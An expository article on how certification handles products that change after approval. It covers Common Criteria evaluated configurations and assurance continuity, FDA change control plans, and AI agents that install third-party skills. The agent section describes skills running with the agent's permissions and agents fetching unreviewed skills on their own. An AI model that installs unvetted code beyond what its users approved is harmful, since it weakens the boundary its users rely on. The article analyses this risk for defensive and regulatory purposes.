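# Certifying systems that change after approval: Common Criteria, medical device change plans, and AI agents with open toolsets

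## What a certificate covers and why later changes matter

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, process or other object meets written requirements. Buyers rely on it when they cannot check a product themselves. For example, a government office that buys a firewall has no practical way to search its code for weaknesses, and a hospital cannot run its own trials on every heart monitor.

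The examination happens at one point in time, but products keep changing, especially software. Two long-standing systems have had to decide what happens to an approval when the product changes. Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of information technology. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before their makers may sell them. Both systems developed around products whose makers decide when to release a new version and what goes into it. Makers have less control over changes to artificial intelligence (AI) agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user by taking actions on a computer. Many agents can add parts written by third parties while in use, without a new version from the maker.

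### What the certifier vouches for

The usual definitions come from the ISO/IEC vocabulary *Conformity assessment* (2020), which defines certification as attestation by a third party. The third party, who is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the object as a user, reviews the evidence and states that the object fulfils specified requirements. If the supplier makes the statement, it is called a declaration. Every such statement has a scope, which is the range of objects or characteristics it covers. According to ISO/IEC, the assurance is not in itself a legal guarantee.

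A certificate also covers only the requirements the product was assessed against, so "certified" means little until the reader knows what those requirements were. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers only the electrical safety of the cord, a pass gives no confidence in the heating element.

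Carnahan and Phelps write that an inspection's results generally apply only to the items inspected or to the production lot the samples came from. Extending them to other items requires a reason to think those items are the same in the relevant respects. For kettles or cables, the reason is that they are made to one design on one production line. Certifiers can keep checking that this is still true by buying samples from shops and retesting them or by auditing the supplier's process controls. This repeated checking is called surveillance.

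All copies of a given software version are identical, so testing one is as good as testing them all. A new version, however, is a new design. The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. A one-line edit may alter how the software checks passwords, and a small new feature may open a network connection that no tester ever probed. Anyone who wants to rely on the old evidence must either repeat the examination, which takes time and money, or show that the change doesn't affect anything the evidence depended on. The second option is cheaper, but it requires a full account of what changed and someone competent to judge it.

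### Common Criteria and FDA device review

Common Criteria is the usual name for the standard ISO/IEC 15408. According to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022), the governments of the United States, Canada, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands drew it up in 1994 to unify their separate Canadian, American and European criteria, so that makers would not have to put one product through several similar evaluations. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) describes the roles in an evaluation. The developer writes a Security Target, which lists the security claims to be evaluated, and assembles evidence that the product meets them. A testing laboratory, usually a private company, checks the evidence against the claims, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. A certification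 body oversees the laboratories, keeps their work consistent and issues the certificate. The certificate applies only to the evaluated configuration, which is the exact version, settings and surroundings that the laboratory examined.

Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which indicate how thoroughly the laboratory examined a product. Sun and colleagues warn against reading them as grades of security. Two products at the same level can have quite different security features, and a product at a higher level may be less suitable for a given use.

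A certificate is valuable to a vendor because members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement recognise one another's certificates. The Common Criteria portal lists 36 members, of which 18 issue certificates and 18 only accept them. The United Kingdom moved from the issuing group to the accepting group in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre explained, in a notice on the Common Criteria *News and Events* page, that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant within wider cybersecurity and that few British developers or buyers asked for it. A standing complaint is that vendors choose their own laboratory and, as Ferreira and colleagues note, may pick one that is cheap, quick or lenient. The arrangement permits this, but the argument does not show how often vendors do it.

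FDA device review puts the examination and the decision in one public agency. As FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* explains, the agency sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely settles what the maker has to file. Some devices, such as an ordinary elastic bandage, need no application before sale. For the rest there are three main routes:

- 510(k): the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market.
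- De Novo: the maker of a novel device with no such predecessor shows that FDA's general controls, with special controls if necessary, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.
- Premarket approval: the maker of a class III device, the highest-risk kind, supplies valid scientific evidence that it is safe and effective for its intended use.

Strictly speaking, none of these produces a certificate. The ISO/IEC vocabulary counts regulators who act for consumers among the parties with a user interest, so their assessments are second-party, and it has no word for a second-party attestation. FDA instead "clears" a 510(k) device and "approves" one that has gone through premarket approval. These distinctions matter little for the question of change, because in both systems an outside body reviews evidence about a product and takes responsibility for a decision, and the product may change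 afterwards.

FDA says in *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device* that its traditional approach was not designed for AI that adapts, and that many changes to AI-driven devices may need a new review before release. One remedy is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which FDA authorizes together with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes listed in the plan without a new marketing submission, the application a maker files before selling a device or a significantly changed version of it.

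### Agents, tools and skills

*Context Matters* (2026), a security study of agent add-ons, defines an AI agent as a system that executes tasks autonomously, while interacting with external services, through a loop of reasoning and action. Typically, a language model processes the user's request, selects an action, processes the result and selects again until it determines that the task is done. A tool is an external function or service that the agent can call during this loop, such as a web search, a calendar or a command line.

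A skill is a package of instructions, and often code, for doing a kind of task. It now commonly takes the form of a folder, which *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) describes as containing a text document named SKILL.md and any scripts and data the writer includes. Once the agent loads the folder, it follows the text as instructions and runs the scripts. The agent picks skills by matching them to the task, and bundled code runs with the agent's permissions, as *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) points out. A skill for formatting invoices can thus read any file that the agent can read, unless something outside the skill prevents it. *SkillTester* (2026) accordingly treats installing a skill as a change both to what the agent can do and to its trust boundary, the line between what its user relies on and what its user does not.

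An agent has an open toolset if the agent or its user can extend its tools and skills after approval, so nobody can list them all in advance. According to figures collected in *Beyond Maliciousness*, one marketplace held 15,082 skills at one count and 73,193 a month later. The paper also gives a wider count of 238,180 skills by March 2026, across three distribution platforms and the code-hosting site GitHub.

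Suppose a small firm has tested an assistant built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and is satisfied with it. An employee with a long document to read sends the assistant the WhatsApp message "clawhub install summarize", which is the sample command on the page for ClawHub's *skill installer*. ClawHub is a public registry of skills. The agent installs the skill and confirms when it is ready, and the skill takes effect in the next session. The page advises users to treat third-party skills as untrusted and to review them before enabling them, but its four-step workflow doesn't include a review. Neither the employee nor whoever tested the assistant has opened the skill's folder. An agent may also install a skill without a person suggesting it. Open Skill Index's *Openclaw clawhub*, a third-party copy of one of OpenClaw's own skills, contains an instruction to use the registry when the agent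 needs "to fetch new skills on the fly".

The skill has had some checking. In January 2026 *Agent Skills in the Wild* rated the vetting of skills as minimal, compared with moderate for browser extensions, but marketplaces began scanning their skills automatically after reports of malicious ones. According to *Context Matters*, ClawHub uses the malware-scanning service VirusTotal and its own detector, which is built on a language model. These scans look for signs of danger in the skill. They don't test whether this firm's assistant, with the skill added, still does what the firm tested it for, and even a skill with nothing malicious in it can change that. Even a careful human review can go out of date, because a skill may fetch content from elsewhere, and *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) warns that this content can change after someone first trusted the skill.

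### A thing, a process or a limit

According to ISO/IEC, an assessor can assess products, designs, processes, services, systems, persons and organizations. For something that changes after approval, three possible objects of assessment need to be distinguished.

An approver can certify one fixed version of a product. The evidence is then as direct as possible, because the laboratory tested that exact version, and anyone can check whether a given copy matches the certificate. However, the certificate doesn't cover a version that differs in any way. A certificate of this kind for the firm's assistant would have to specify the versions of the language model, the standing instructions, and every tool and skill. After the WhatsApp message, the firm would be running an agent that nobody had approved.

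Alternatively, the approver can examine how the people responsible for the thing decide on, test and release changes to it. Certifiers have long done this for businesses' management systems, and the best-known standard they use is ISO 9001, which covers quality. As Carnahan and Phelps describe it, the certifier assesses an organization's documented policies and procedures, then continually audits how the organization carries them out. The organization can keep making changes without voiding the approval. But a sound procedure can still let through a bad version, and the approval gives no assurance about changes that bypass the procedure, as the employee's did.

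Finally, a certificate could cover a limit on what the system may do, whatever it consists of. Carnahan and Phelps give a similar example with water pipes. A design standard might prescribe copper of a certain gauge, while a performance standard prescribes only the pressure the pipe must withstand and leaves the material to the manufacturer. A comparable rule for the assistant would be that it can never send files outside the firm's network, no matter which skills it has loaded. The pipe still has to be tested, since a new material may burst, and a rule for an agent is likewise only as reliable as whatever enforces it. *Authoring Agent Skills* recommends putting procedures that call for judgement in a skill, and requirements that must hold every time in a hook, a piece of code that runs automatically at set points in the agent's work. An approver could examine that code once and rely on it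 as skills are added and removed, provided that no skill can alter or bypass it. The approval would cover only the stated limit, so an assistant that cannot send files out could still delete them or summarise a contract wrongly.

A single approval can cover the system as examined, the procedure for changing it, and the limit on what it may do. FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* describes an approval that combines all three. When FDA authorizes a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), it has reviewed a particular device and a protocol for modifying it, and the planned modifications must stay within the device's intended use. Each of the three needs its own kind of evidence, and a change that leaves one valid may invalidate another. When an agent installs its own skills, a certifier has to determine which of the three they can still vouch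 for after the change.

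## What exactly a Common Criteria certificate applies to

A Common Criteria certificate applies to the evaluated configuration, which is one exact version of a product, set up in a way the developer's instructions allow, in surroundings that meet stated conditions. Patel (2026) stresses in *SoK*, a study of how evaluations go wrong, that the resulting claim is narrow. It doesn't extend to other settings or to the next release, and it doesn't mean that the product is free of vulnerabilities. The laboratory may never have looked at the features customers use most.

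### What fixes the configuration

The developer and the laboratory use the Security Target to agree on what the laboratory will examine, and after the evaluation buyers can use it to check what the laboratory examined. Common Criteria (2022), the current edition of the standard, prescribes the document's contents. The Security Target identifies the product by developer, name and version number. It then describes the security problem, which consists of the threats, any rules that the organization using the product imposes, and assumptions about the product's surroundings. The rest divides the solution between the product and its surroundings, and states the product's share as requirements in a standardized language.

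The Target of Evaluation (TOE) is everything inside the boundary defined in the Security Target. It can be a whole product, part of one, or several together. The standard's examples include the address-translation part of a firewall and a smartcard chip without its cryptographic processor. Everything outside the boundary counts as the operational environment, even if it ships with the TOE. The Security Target has to describe both the physical scope (hardware, firmware, software and manuals) and the logical scope (functions) clearly enough to leave no doubt whether a given part or feature is inside.

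A version number alone is a weak identifier, so the developer also supplies a configuration list of the items that make up the TOE. This list is meant to show that the build the laboratory evaluates is the one named on the certificate. According to Patel, a recurring failure is evidence that gives a version number without linking it to the firmware image the laboratory received.

Evaluators take the assumptions about the environment as true and do not test them, though they do look out for assumptions that are unrealistic for the type of product. The Security Target may state, for example, that the consoles stand in a restricted area, that users will not write down their passwords, or that nobody will connect the TOE to an untrusted network. Common Criteria allows assumptions only about the environment, not about the TOE's behavior, because the purpose of the evaluation is to check claims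 about the TOE. The TOE boundary therefore determines what the laboratory tests and what it assumes. If a third party won't provide evidence about a component, the component becomes part of the environment, and the Security Target states that it must work as intended.

The settings come from the guidance, the instructions for installing and running the product in its evaluated state. An operating system can run in many configurations, some of them insecure. The guidance limits these to one, or to a set with no differences that matter for security. Patel, a former evaluator, describes how the laboratory begins by unpacking a device and following these instructions. This can fail because steps are missing, later firmware has renamed a menu, or a mistake causes a factory reset. Some settings disappear at the next reboot unless the administrator saves them, and the instructions may leave that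 step out. The instructions are often in a separate Common Criteria supplement, so an administrator can run a certified product for years without learning that the supplement exists.

### Assurance levels and exact conformance

A Security Target contains functional requirements, which describe what the TOE does, and assurance requirements, which describe how the evaluator gains confidence that the TOE does it. The evaluation assurance levels are ready-made sets of assurance requirements. According to a description of EAL4 that jim (2002) quoted on a cryptography mailing list, the evaluator's analysis uses the low-level design of the TOE's modules and a subset of the implementation, and an independent search for vulnerabilities supports the testing.

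An assurance level is therefore meaningless without the functional requirements. Shapiro, in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, imagines a program that very reliably paints the screen red. It could earn EAL4 and still be useless to a buyer who needs a black screen.

Protection Profiles supply standard requirements for a class of product, such as operating systems. For network devices, ND iTC, the technical community responsible for that class, publishes a profile and a companion document with the actions an evaluator performs to check each functional requirement. The authors of a profile choose how closely a Security Target has to follow it:

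- Demonstrable conformance: the Security Target solves the security problem in the profile in an equivalent or more restrictive way, and explains how it meets any requirement it leaves out.
- Strict conformance: it includes every requirement and may add others.
- Exact conformance: it includes every requirement and adds none.

Exact conformance is the newer model. Common Criteria's *Publications* page lists a 2021 addendum to the previous edition that covers it, and the 2022 edition made it part of the standard. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the fifth edition of the standard's first part, keeps the sections on it under the same headings. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the United States scheme, has dropped assurance levels in favour of exact conformance.

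A Protection Profile is meant to hold every product in a class to the same requirements, so that buyers can compare them. In practice, the products' Security Targets still differ somewhat. A profile can contain optional requirements and requirements that offer a choice, such as between several methods of generating keys. A vendor can also combine two profiles, but only if each lists the other as allowed.

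According to Patel, exact conformance makes products within a class comparable but gives up graded depth of evaluation, while the assurance levels do the reverse. The profile-based evaluations Patel describes are modest in depth. Evaluators search public sources for vulnerabilities and try to exploit what they find, assuming an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. A fixed list of requirements can also fit a real product badly. One profile required devices to store audit records locally, but a shipping product had no such storage, and the US scheme had to settle the matter with a formal decision.

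### One Security Target: Windows 2000

Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in October 2002. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 achieves Common Criteria security certification* (2002) reports that the work took three years and cost millions of dollars. According to Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation*, the target of evaluation (TOE) includes three editions (Professional, Server and Advanced Server), each with Service Pack 3 and patch 326886. An appendix to the Security Target lists the operating system's binary files, so an administrator can compare a machine against the list. The evaluation does not cover a copy with Service Pack 2, a copy with Service Pack 3 but without the patch, or the applications that people install on top.

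Most of the functional requirements come from the Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP), to which Microsoft added some enhancements. According to the passage Shapiro reproduces, CAPP is meant for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against accidental or casual attempts to breach security. It is not meant to protect against determined attacks by hostile, well-funded outsiders, and it does not fully address malicious developers or administrators. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) quotes a further condition, that a product conforming to CAPP is suitable for a network only if the entire network operates under the same constraints and within a single management domain. A closed company network could meet this condition, but the Internet does not.

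A more recent certificate for Windows specifies the version even more precisely. Centro Criptológico Nacional (2025), the Spanish certification body, certified Windows 11, Windows Server 2025 and a product it calls Azure Stack HCI. The notice in BOE (2025), Spain's official gazette, ties the decision to version 0.02 of the Security Target, dated July 2, 2025. Centro Criptológico Nacional's certification report gives build numbers such as 10.0.26100.1 and adds all critical updates as of July 1, 2025. A machine with the August updates is already a different version, and separate rules for changed products determine whether it can keep the certificate. Product names are less dependable than build numbers, since Microsoft (2025) uses the name Azure Local in its Security Target for what the certificate calls Azure Stack HCI.

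The gazette has the words "PP compliant" in place of an assurance level. The Security Target claims exact conformance to a profile for general-purpose operating systems, with add-on modules for functions such as wireless networking and virtual private networks. Exact conformance meant that Microsoft could not add "some enhancements" this time, so the certificate does not cover any Windows security feature for which the profile and modules contain no requirement.

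### Leaving the evaluated configuration

Under Common Criteria, buyers should check that the security problem in the Security Target matches their own, that their operating environment meets the stated conditions, and that they have followed the guidance. If any of these checks fails, they cannot rely on the assurance. The certificate is still accurate for the configuration the laboratory evaluated, but it may have little bearing on the product as they use it.

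Suppose an administrator turns on a feature that the evaluation excluded, such as an old encryption option that one remaining client needs. If the guidance permits the feature and the boundary excludes it, the certificate still supports the claims about the TOE but none about the feature. If the guidance requires the feature to stay off, the certificate no longer supports any claim about the machine as it now runs. Much of the evidence may still hold, since the code that checks passwords has not changed, but nobody has examined whether the feature lets someone bypass that code. Turning the feature off should restore the evaluated configuration if it left no other changes behind. Patel points out that no warning appears when a machine leaves that configuration, and therefore wants devices to have a command that reports whether they are still in it. Patel notes that cryptographic modules have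 had similar indicators for years.

A certificate covers the same software on other hardware only in some cases, depending on whether the Security Target treats the hardware as part of the TOE or part of its environment. If the hardware is part of the TOE, a different machine is a different TOE. If it is part of the environment, the Security Target has to identify what the software needs, and it can do this loosely or tightly. In one of the standard's examples, the requirement is a standard PC with a dual-core processor of at least 2.10 GHz, 4 GB of memory and a particular operating system, so any PC that fits this description is acceptable, while in another it is a single model of chip.

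Cryptography can tie software closely to its hardware. NIAP requires a separate validation certificate for many of the algorithms a vendor claims, and Patel reports cases where the vendor obtained that certificate on a different processor from the one in the target of evaluation. Keys also depend on random numbers from a physical noise source in the machine, so identical code may produce weaker keys on a machine with a poorer source.

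A plug-in from outside the boundary becomes part of the TOE's environment when someone installs it. The certificate does not cover the plug-in, and which of its claims about the TOE still hold depends on the assumptions and on how well the two are separated. One of the standard's sample assumptions is that the TOE is the only application on the workstation, and a plug-in that is an application in its own right would make that false. If the Security Target allows for other software, and the laboratory examined the mechanism that separates it from the TOE, the claims about the TOE still hold. A plug-in that runs inside the same program usually has no such barrier, and according to the standard, components without separation can bypass or modify one another's security functions. The summarizing skill that the employee installed in the earlier example is of this kind. Common Criteria has a procedure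 for products built on a certified component, but it involves evaluating the combination.

An assumption about the environment can also turn out to be false. Suppose the Security Target assumes that users do not write down their passwords, but they do. Under the standard's rule, the buyer then cannot rely on the assurance, regardless of how much the assumption mattered. This doesn't refute the evaluation, because its result was always conditional on the assumption.

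The Security Target traces each threat and each assumption to the security objectives that deal with it, so a reader could use it to judge which protections a broken assumption affects. For example, the reader might work out that written-down passwords undermine the protection against an outsider logging in as an employee, but not the encryption of traffic between two servers. No laboratory would have checked that analysis.

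### Accurate but uninformative?

Shapiro, then working on operating-system security at Johns Hopkins University, argued that the Windows 2000 certificate was accurate but worth almost nothing to a buyer who used Windows in the ordinary way. In his plain-language reading, the conditions in CAPP meant keeping the machine off the Internet, running no e-mail, and installing software only from developers you trust completely. Microsoft had announced the certificate in a press release with "Highest Level of Security Evaluation" in its headline, although the certificate was at EAL4, the fourth of seven levels.

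The condition about networks supports Shapiro's point about the Internet. His further remark, that buyers probably shouldn't install a word processor, goes further than the text. A profile that does not fully address malicious developers leaves a risk with the buyer, but it does not rule out their products.

Shapiro was wrong to write that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. The description of the level quoted on the mailing list includes examining a subset of the implementation and searching independently for vulnerabilities. (He also had a competing research system, EROS, which he expected to reach EAL7.) Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that people often overstate what an assurance level means, but granted that Shapiro had the general idea. The mistake does little to weaken Shapiro's criticism of the certificate.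 In a later exchange, *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Shapiro, 2002), he agreed that the level concerns only assurance and the profile specifies the functionality. A thorough examination therefore cannot make up for requirements missing from the profile.

The certificate was narrow because CAPP's requirements were undemanding, not because Microsoft had drawn the boundary around a small, convenient part of Windows. Shapiro conceded that CAPP was the most complete standardized profile for operating systems at the time, and added that commercial Unix-based systems were no better, though harder to penetrate. Exact conformance would not have helped. It stops a vendor from picking the requirements that suit it, but if the profile is weak, every product in the class gets the same weak certificate.

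The reply to Shapiro is that an explicit scope makes the claim checkable. He made his case about the profile by comparing the published conditions with how people use the product, without needing the Windows source code or the laboratory's report. If Microsoft had obtained only a statement that Windows 2000 was "secure", he would have had no conditions to compare with actual use.

The standard also has rules against using a narrow scope to mislead buyers. Nobody may present the evaluation of part of a product as an evaluation of the whole, and the product type named in the Security Target must not be misleading. The 2022 edition gives examples of misleading types, including a PC operating system that is secure only if the PC has no network connection, floppy drive or CD/DVD player, and a firewall that is secure only if everyone who can connect through it is benign. The operating system example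 is close to Shapiro's complaint, although CAPP did permit a network under single management.

This reply holds for careful readers, but Patel observes that buyers rarely open the Security Target or the certification report, and the laboratory's full technical report is not published. NIAP's report on the data-analysis product Splunk Enterprise 8.1 states that it applies only to the specific version and configuration evaluated and is not a government endorsement. Someone who has only seen the word "certified" in a sales brochure will not know this.

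A developer can also change an explicit scope. If someone finds a vulnerability in a certified product, Common Criteria permits the developer either to correct the TOE or to rewrite the Security Target so that the vulnerability falls outside it. Both options require re-evaluation to maintain the assurance, but the second leaves the vulnerability in the product.

### How boundaries go wrong

Patel's study describes boundary errors from the evaluator's side. It draws on the standard and its methodology, NIAP's profiles, published Security Targets and certification reports, earlier research, and Patel's experience evaluating network and server products at an accredited US laboratory between 2019 and 2021. Patel sorted the failures into nine classes, following the order of an evaluation. Each failure had to recur across vendors and product categories, correspond to an identifiable step in the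 evaluator's work, and be preventable by the product team beforehand. The study is qualitative and does not estimate how often the failures occur.

The earliest errors occur in drawing the boundary, and they take three forms. If the boundary is too broad, the vendor must supply design evidence and test access for components it doesn't control, such as a bundled third-party library, and the evaluation stalls. If it is too narrow, the certificate leaves out parts that customers rely on. The vendor can also assign security functions to the environment. If it states in the Security Target that a company directory handles authentication, authentication becomes an assumption that the laboratory never tests. Each transfer may be reasonable by itself, but enough of them leave the laboratory little to evaluate.

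Patel attributes these errors mainly to the people who set the scope. Marketing staff want to certify as much as possible, while a consultant may aim for the smallest claim that a laboratory will accept. Both set the boundary before anyone checks whether the vendor can produce evidence for everything inside it. Correcting the boundary late is expensive because the test plans and guidance depend on it.

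The public evidence for this class consists largely of two revision histories. One Security Target from the Canadian scheme records that the developer "Expanded the TOE boundary to address certifier ORs", meaning points the certifier had raised. Another, for Red Hat's JBoss Enterprise Application Platform, shows requirements removed in one revision and components added to the TOE in a later one. Both records show that boundaries move during evaluations, and the Canadian one suggests that certifiers sometimes catch a boundary that is too narrow. Neither shows how many boundaries are certified despite being too narrow, or how many buyers they mislead. The study relies on argument and one evaluator's experience under one national scheme for those points.

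Patel recommends that, before signing a contract, the vendor write down who will supply the design evidence and test access for each component inside the proposed boundary. If nobody will supply them for a component, Patel says the vendor should get a written commitment or move the boundary to exclude that component. This should prevent many of the stalls caused by a boundary that is too broad, but it gives a vendor no reason to widen one that is too narrow. Excluding a component also makes the certificate cover less.

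## When a changed product keeps its certificate

Customers running the version of Windows 11 certified in 2025 left the evaluated configuration if they installed the August updates, but without the updates they kept any flaws those would have fixed. Repeating the full evaluation every month would be impractical, so Common Criteria has rules, called assurance continuity, for reusing an earlier evaluation when a product changes.

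The Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB) maintains these rules for the countries in the recognition arrangement. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) is version 2.2 of the rules. Version 3.1, available in Japanese translation as CCDB's *保証継続* (2024), keeps most of the text but allows maintenance for longer. Both versions set minimum requirements, and national schemes may add to them. The Swedish certification body bases its procedure on version 3.1, according to CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025).

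### Maintenance, re-evaluation and re-assessment

The rules compare every change with the assurance baseline, the body of evidence and evaluation results behind the certificate.

Maintenance extends the existing certificate to a changed version. The developer has to show that the changes have not adversely affected the assurance baseline, and no laboratory examines the changed product itself.

If the developer cannot show this, or chooses not to try, the changed version needs re-evaluation. A laboratory then examines it, reusing earlier results that still apply, and the certification body issues a new certificate. That version becomes the baseline for later changes.

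Re-assessment is for a certified product that has not changed. Because attackers learn new methods, the laboratory updates its vulnerability analysis and, if necessary, tries to break into the product again. The laboratory assumes an attacker as strong as the one in the original evaluation.

CCDB states that maintenance gives no assurance against vulnerabilities or attack methods discovered since the original certificate. Maintenance only compares two versions of a product. If the old version resisted the attacks known in 2024, and the new one differs only in the wording of a menu, the new one should resist those attacks too. The comparison cannot show whether either version resists an attack first published in 2026.

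### From a change to a verdict

Newer arrangements let a laboratory assess a developer's patch procedure in advance, but under the basic rules the developer makes a separate case for each changed version. It begins with an impact analysis, which has five steps:

1. The developer identifies the certified version and the evidence that supported its certificate.
2. It describes every change to the product and to the development environment, which includes the tools, sites and procedures used to build and deliver the product. The description must show what the developer did, though not necessarily how.
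3. It goes through the assurance requirements in turn and works out which evidence each change affects. This can include the Security Target, the configuration list, the design documents, the guidance, the tests and the vulnerability analysis.
4. It updates that evidence and tests the product again, for example by repeating a sample of the tests from the original evaluation.
5. It concludes whether each change, and all of them together, has a minor or major impact on assurance.

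It isn't always easy to tell which evidence a change affects. In the CCDB's example, a product gets a new graphical interface. If customers still receive the product in the same way, the evidence about secure delivery holds. It's harder to tell whether the new interface has altered the part of the design that the laboratory studied.

The developer writes all this up in an impact analysis report and sends it to the certification body that issued the certificate. The body reads it alongside the original certificate, the Security Target, the certification report and the laboratory's technical report. It usually discusses the analysis with the developer before giving its decision.

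If the body agrees that the changes are minor, it adds the new version to an addendum on its list of certified products and publishes a maintenance report describing what changed. The existing certificate then covers the new version too, so the body doesn't issue a new one. A laboratory takes part in maintenance only when the developer has changed its development environment. The laboratory then re-examines only the affected assurance requirements, in what CCDB calls a subset evaluation.

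If the body finds the impact major, the developer must have the product re-evaluated to get a certificate for the changed version. The laboratory can still use the impact analysis report to see which parts have stayed the same. A developer that expects a finding of major impact can skip the report and go straight to re-evaluation.

### Minor and major changes

Under Common Criteria, a change is major if it affects assurance enough that an independent evaluator must repeat some work on the product, and minor otherwise. CCDB distinguishes the effect on assurance from the effect on the product, so the size of a change does not determine whether it is major or minor. FDA's test for requiring a new submission instead concerns the device's safety and effectiveness.

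CCDB's typical minor changes include:

- new hardware or other software outside the boundary of the TOE, provided that its interface with the TOE stays the same
- a change to the TOE that affects none of the assurance evidence
- corrections of grammar, spelling or layout in the evidence
- a new product name
- a change of development tool, if the developer can show that it has no effect on other assurance measures

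Its typical major changes include:

- adding, removing or altering a security functional requirement
- adding or removing an assurance requirement
- a set of minor changes that together have a major impact on security

Version 3.1 makes an exception to the rule on assurance requirements. A developer can add requirements for how it receives flaw reports and fixes the flaws, and keep the same certificate, once a laboratory has checked the procedures. Version 3.1 also lists changes to the measures protecting the confidentiality and integrity of the development environment as typically major.

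Small changes to a smartcard can have large effects. According to the Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2017), moving an unchanged chip design to another factory is typically a major change. Chips from the new factory may leak more information through side channels such as power consumption, so a laboratory has to test them. Adding a function to one block of a chip may need only a limited design edit, but if the design tools then lay out the whole chip again, the result is physically a new chip and needs full testing. By contrast, putting a non-payment application on a payment card can be a minor change if the application complies with the card's security guidance and the analysis finds no side effects.

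Whether a change is major or minor also depends on how closely the laboratory examined the original product. At EAL1, the lowest assurance level, the evidence doesn't include the source code, so CCDB lists a source code change as an example of a minor change, though the developer still has to test it. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) runs the Japanese scheme. For products at EAL4, the checklist in IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance* (2023) requires re-evaluation if the developer changes the source code of a module identified in the evaluation. The same edit can therefore be major at EAL4 and minor at EAL1, where there was no examination of the source code for it to invalidate. As a result, developers have the most freedom to change the products with the least evidence behind them.

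When a change is neither clearly minor nor clearly major, the developer has to justify its rating. IPA gives a model argument for an imaginary product that used to wait about ten seconds after losing a connection before displaying an error message, and now waits three. The change affects both the specification and the administrator's guidance, but the developer rates it minor because the message and error number are the same, no other process depends on the timing, and the administrator has no security task during the wait.

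CCDB concedes that there is no fixed method for telling minor changes from major ones, since nobody can foresee every change to every product. It adds that a bug fix may be either. A fix might correct a misspelled message or rewrite the code that decides who can log in. Huynh, in *A Multi-Level Model for Common Criteria Certificate Maintenance*, calls the middle ground "extremely fuzzy" and proposes replacing the two categories with several predefined levels of change. The US rules for cryptographic modules already had a set procedure for each level of change. More levels would make the required work easier to predict, but somebody would still have to decide which level each bug fix belongs to.

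### When minor changes add up

Changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, one update might let users upload pictures, and a later one might let the product open any uploaded file. Each could pass as minor, but together they might allow a user to run a program on the server. CCDB therefore requires the developer to judge the combined effect as well as each change, and requires re-evaluation if the combined effect is major. Version 3.1 applies this rule explicitly to a series of maintenance rounds.

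The rule works only if the developer compares each new version with the one originally certified. If it compares each version only with the previous one, many small changes can add up to a large one that it never reports. IPA prevents this by requiring the report to describe every change since the original certification, including those accepted in earlier rounds and those the developer thinks are irrelevant to security. If the developer can show that each change has little impact but cannot show this for the changes combined, IPA's checklist calls for re-evaluation.

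### CertAgent's update of March 2025

CertAgent/Dhuma, made by Information Security Corporation (ISC), is software that issues digital certificates, the electronic documents computers use to prove their identity. (These are unrelated to Common Criteria certificates.) NIAP issued the product's Common Criteria certificate on September 3, 2024. The certificate applied to version 8.0 at patch level 0.2, according to *Information Security Corporation CertAgent/Dhuma v8.0 patch level 0.2*, the product's entry on sec-certs, a website that collects data about certificates.

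Six months later the US scheme extended the certificate to patch level 0.4. The published account is CCEVS's *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Information Security Corporation CertAgent/Dhuma v8.0* (2025). CCEVS, the Common Criteria Evaluation and Validation Scheme, is the scheme that NIAP runs. ISC had made six modifications:

- Administrators can now delete a request for a digital certificate that they created by mistake.
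- If an administrator turns off a certain setting, the software accepts requests signed with SHA-1, an outdated method, as well as newer ones.
- Under heavy load on Linux, parallel processes had sometimes interfered with each other and put wrong dates in digital certificates. ISC corrected this.
- Some web pages had not filtered what users typed, which might have allowed cross-site scripting, an attack that makes a web page run the attacker's code. ISC added the missing filters.
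- A banner has a new background colour that meets accessibility guidelines.
- A request with no name in it had shut down the software if it ran with an Oracle database and outside the evaluated configuration. It no longer does.

ISC rated all six minor, individually and together. It argued mainly that it had not changed the interfaces of the security functions, the functional requirements or the security functions themselves. This argument was strong because the laboratory had been required to examine a basic description of the interfaces but not the internal design or the source code, according to the assurance requirements that sec-certs lists for CertAgent.

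The argument about SHA-1 relies on the evaluated configuration. The guidance requires administrators to keep the setting on, in which case patch level 0.4 rejects SHA-1 just as earlier versions did. ISC added the setting for customers whose older programs still sign with SHA-1. Those customers leave the evaluated configuration when they turn it off, so the certificate doesn't cover their use of the product. The verdict is correct under the rules, even though the update lets customers run the product in a weaker way.

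To test the fix for the wrong dates, ISC ran more than a million operations through each of four functions and checked the dates in the results. It rated the fix minor because the dates were now correct. This is reasonable, since buyers would already have expected correct dates.

The scripting flaw better illustrates the difference between security and assurance. A buyer might well consider it the most important item on the list, but ISC rated the fix minor because it changed no security function and affected no requirement. ISC's argument didn't depend on how serious the flaw was. ISC acknowledged that earlier versions had contained the flaw. Under CCDB's rules, adding a version to the addendum doesn't remove the earlier ones, so a customer can keep running an unfixed version that the certificate covers.

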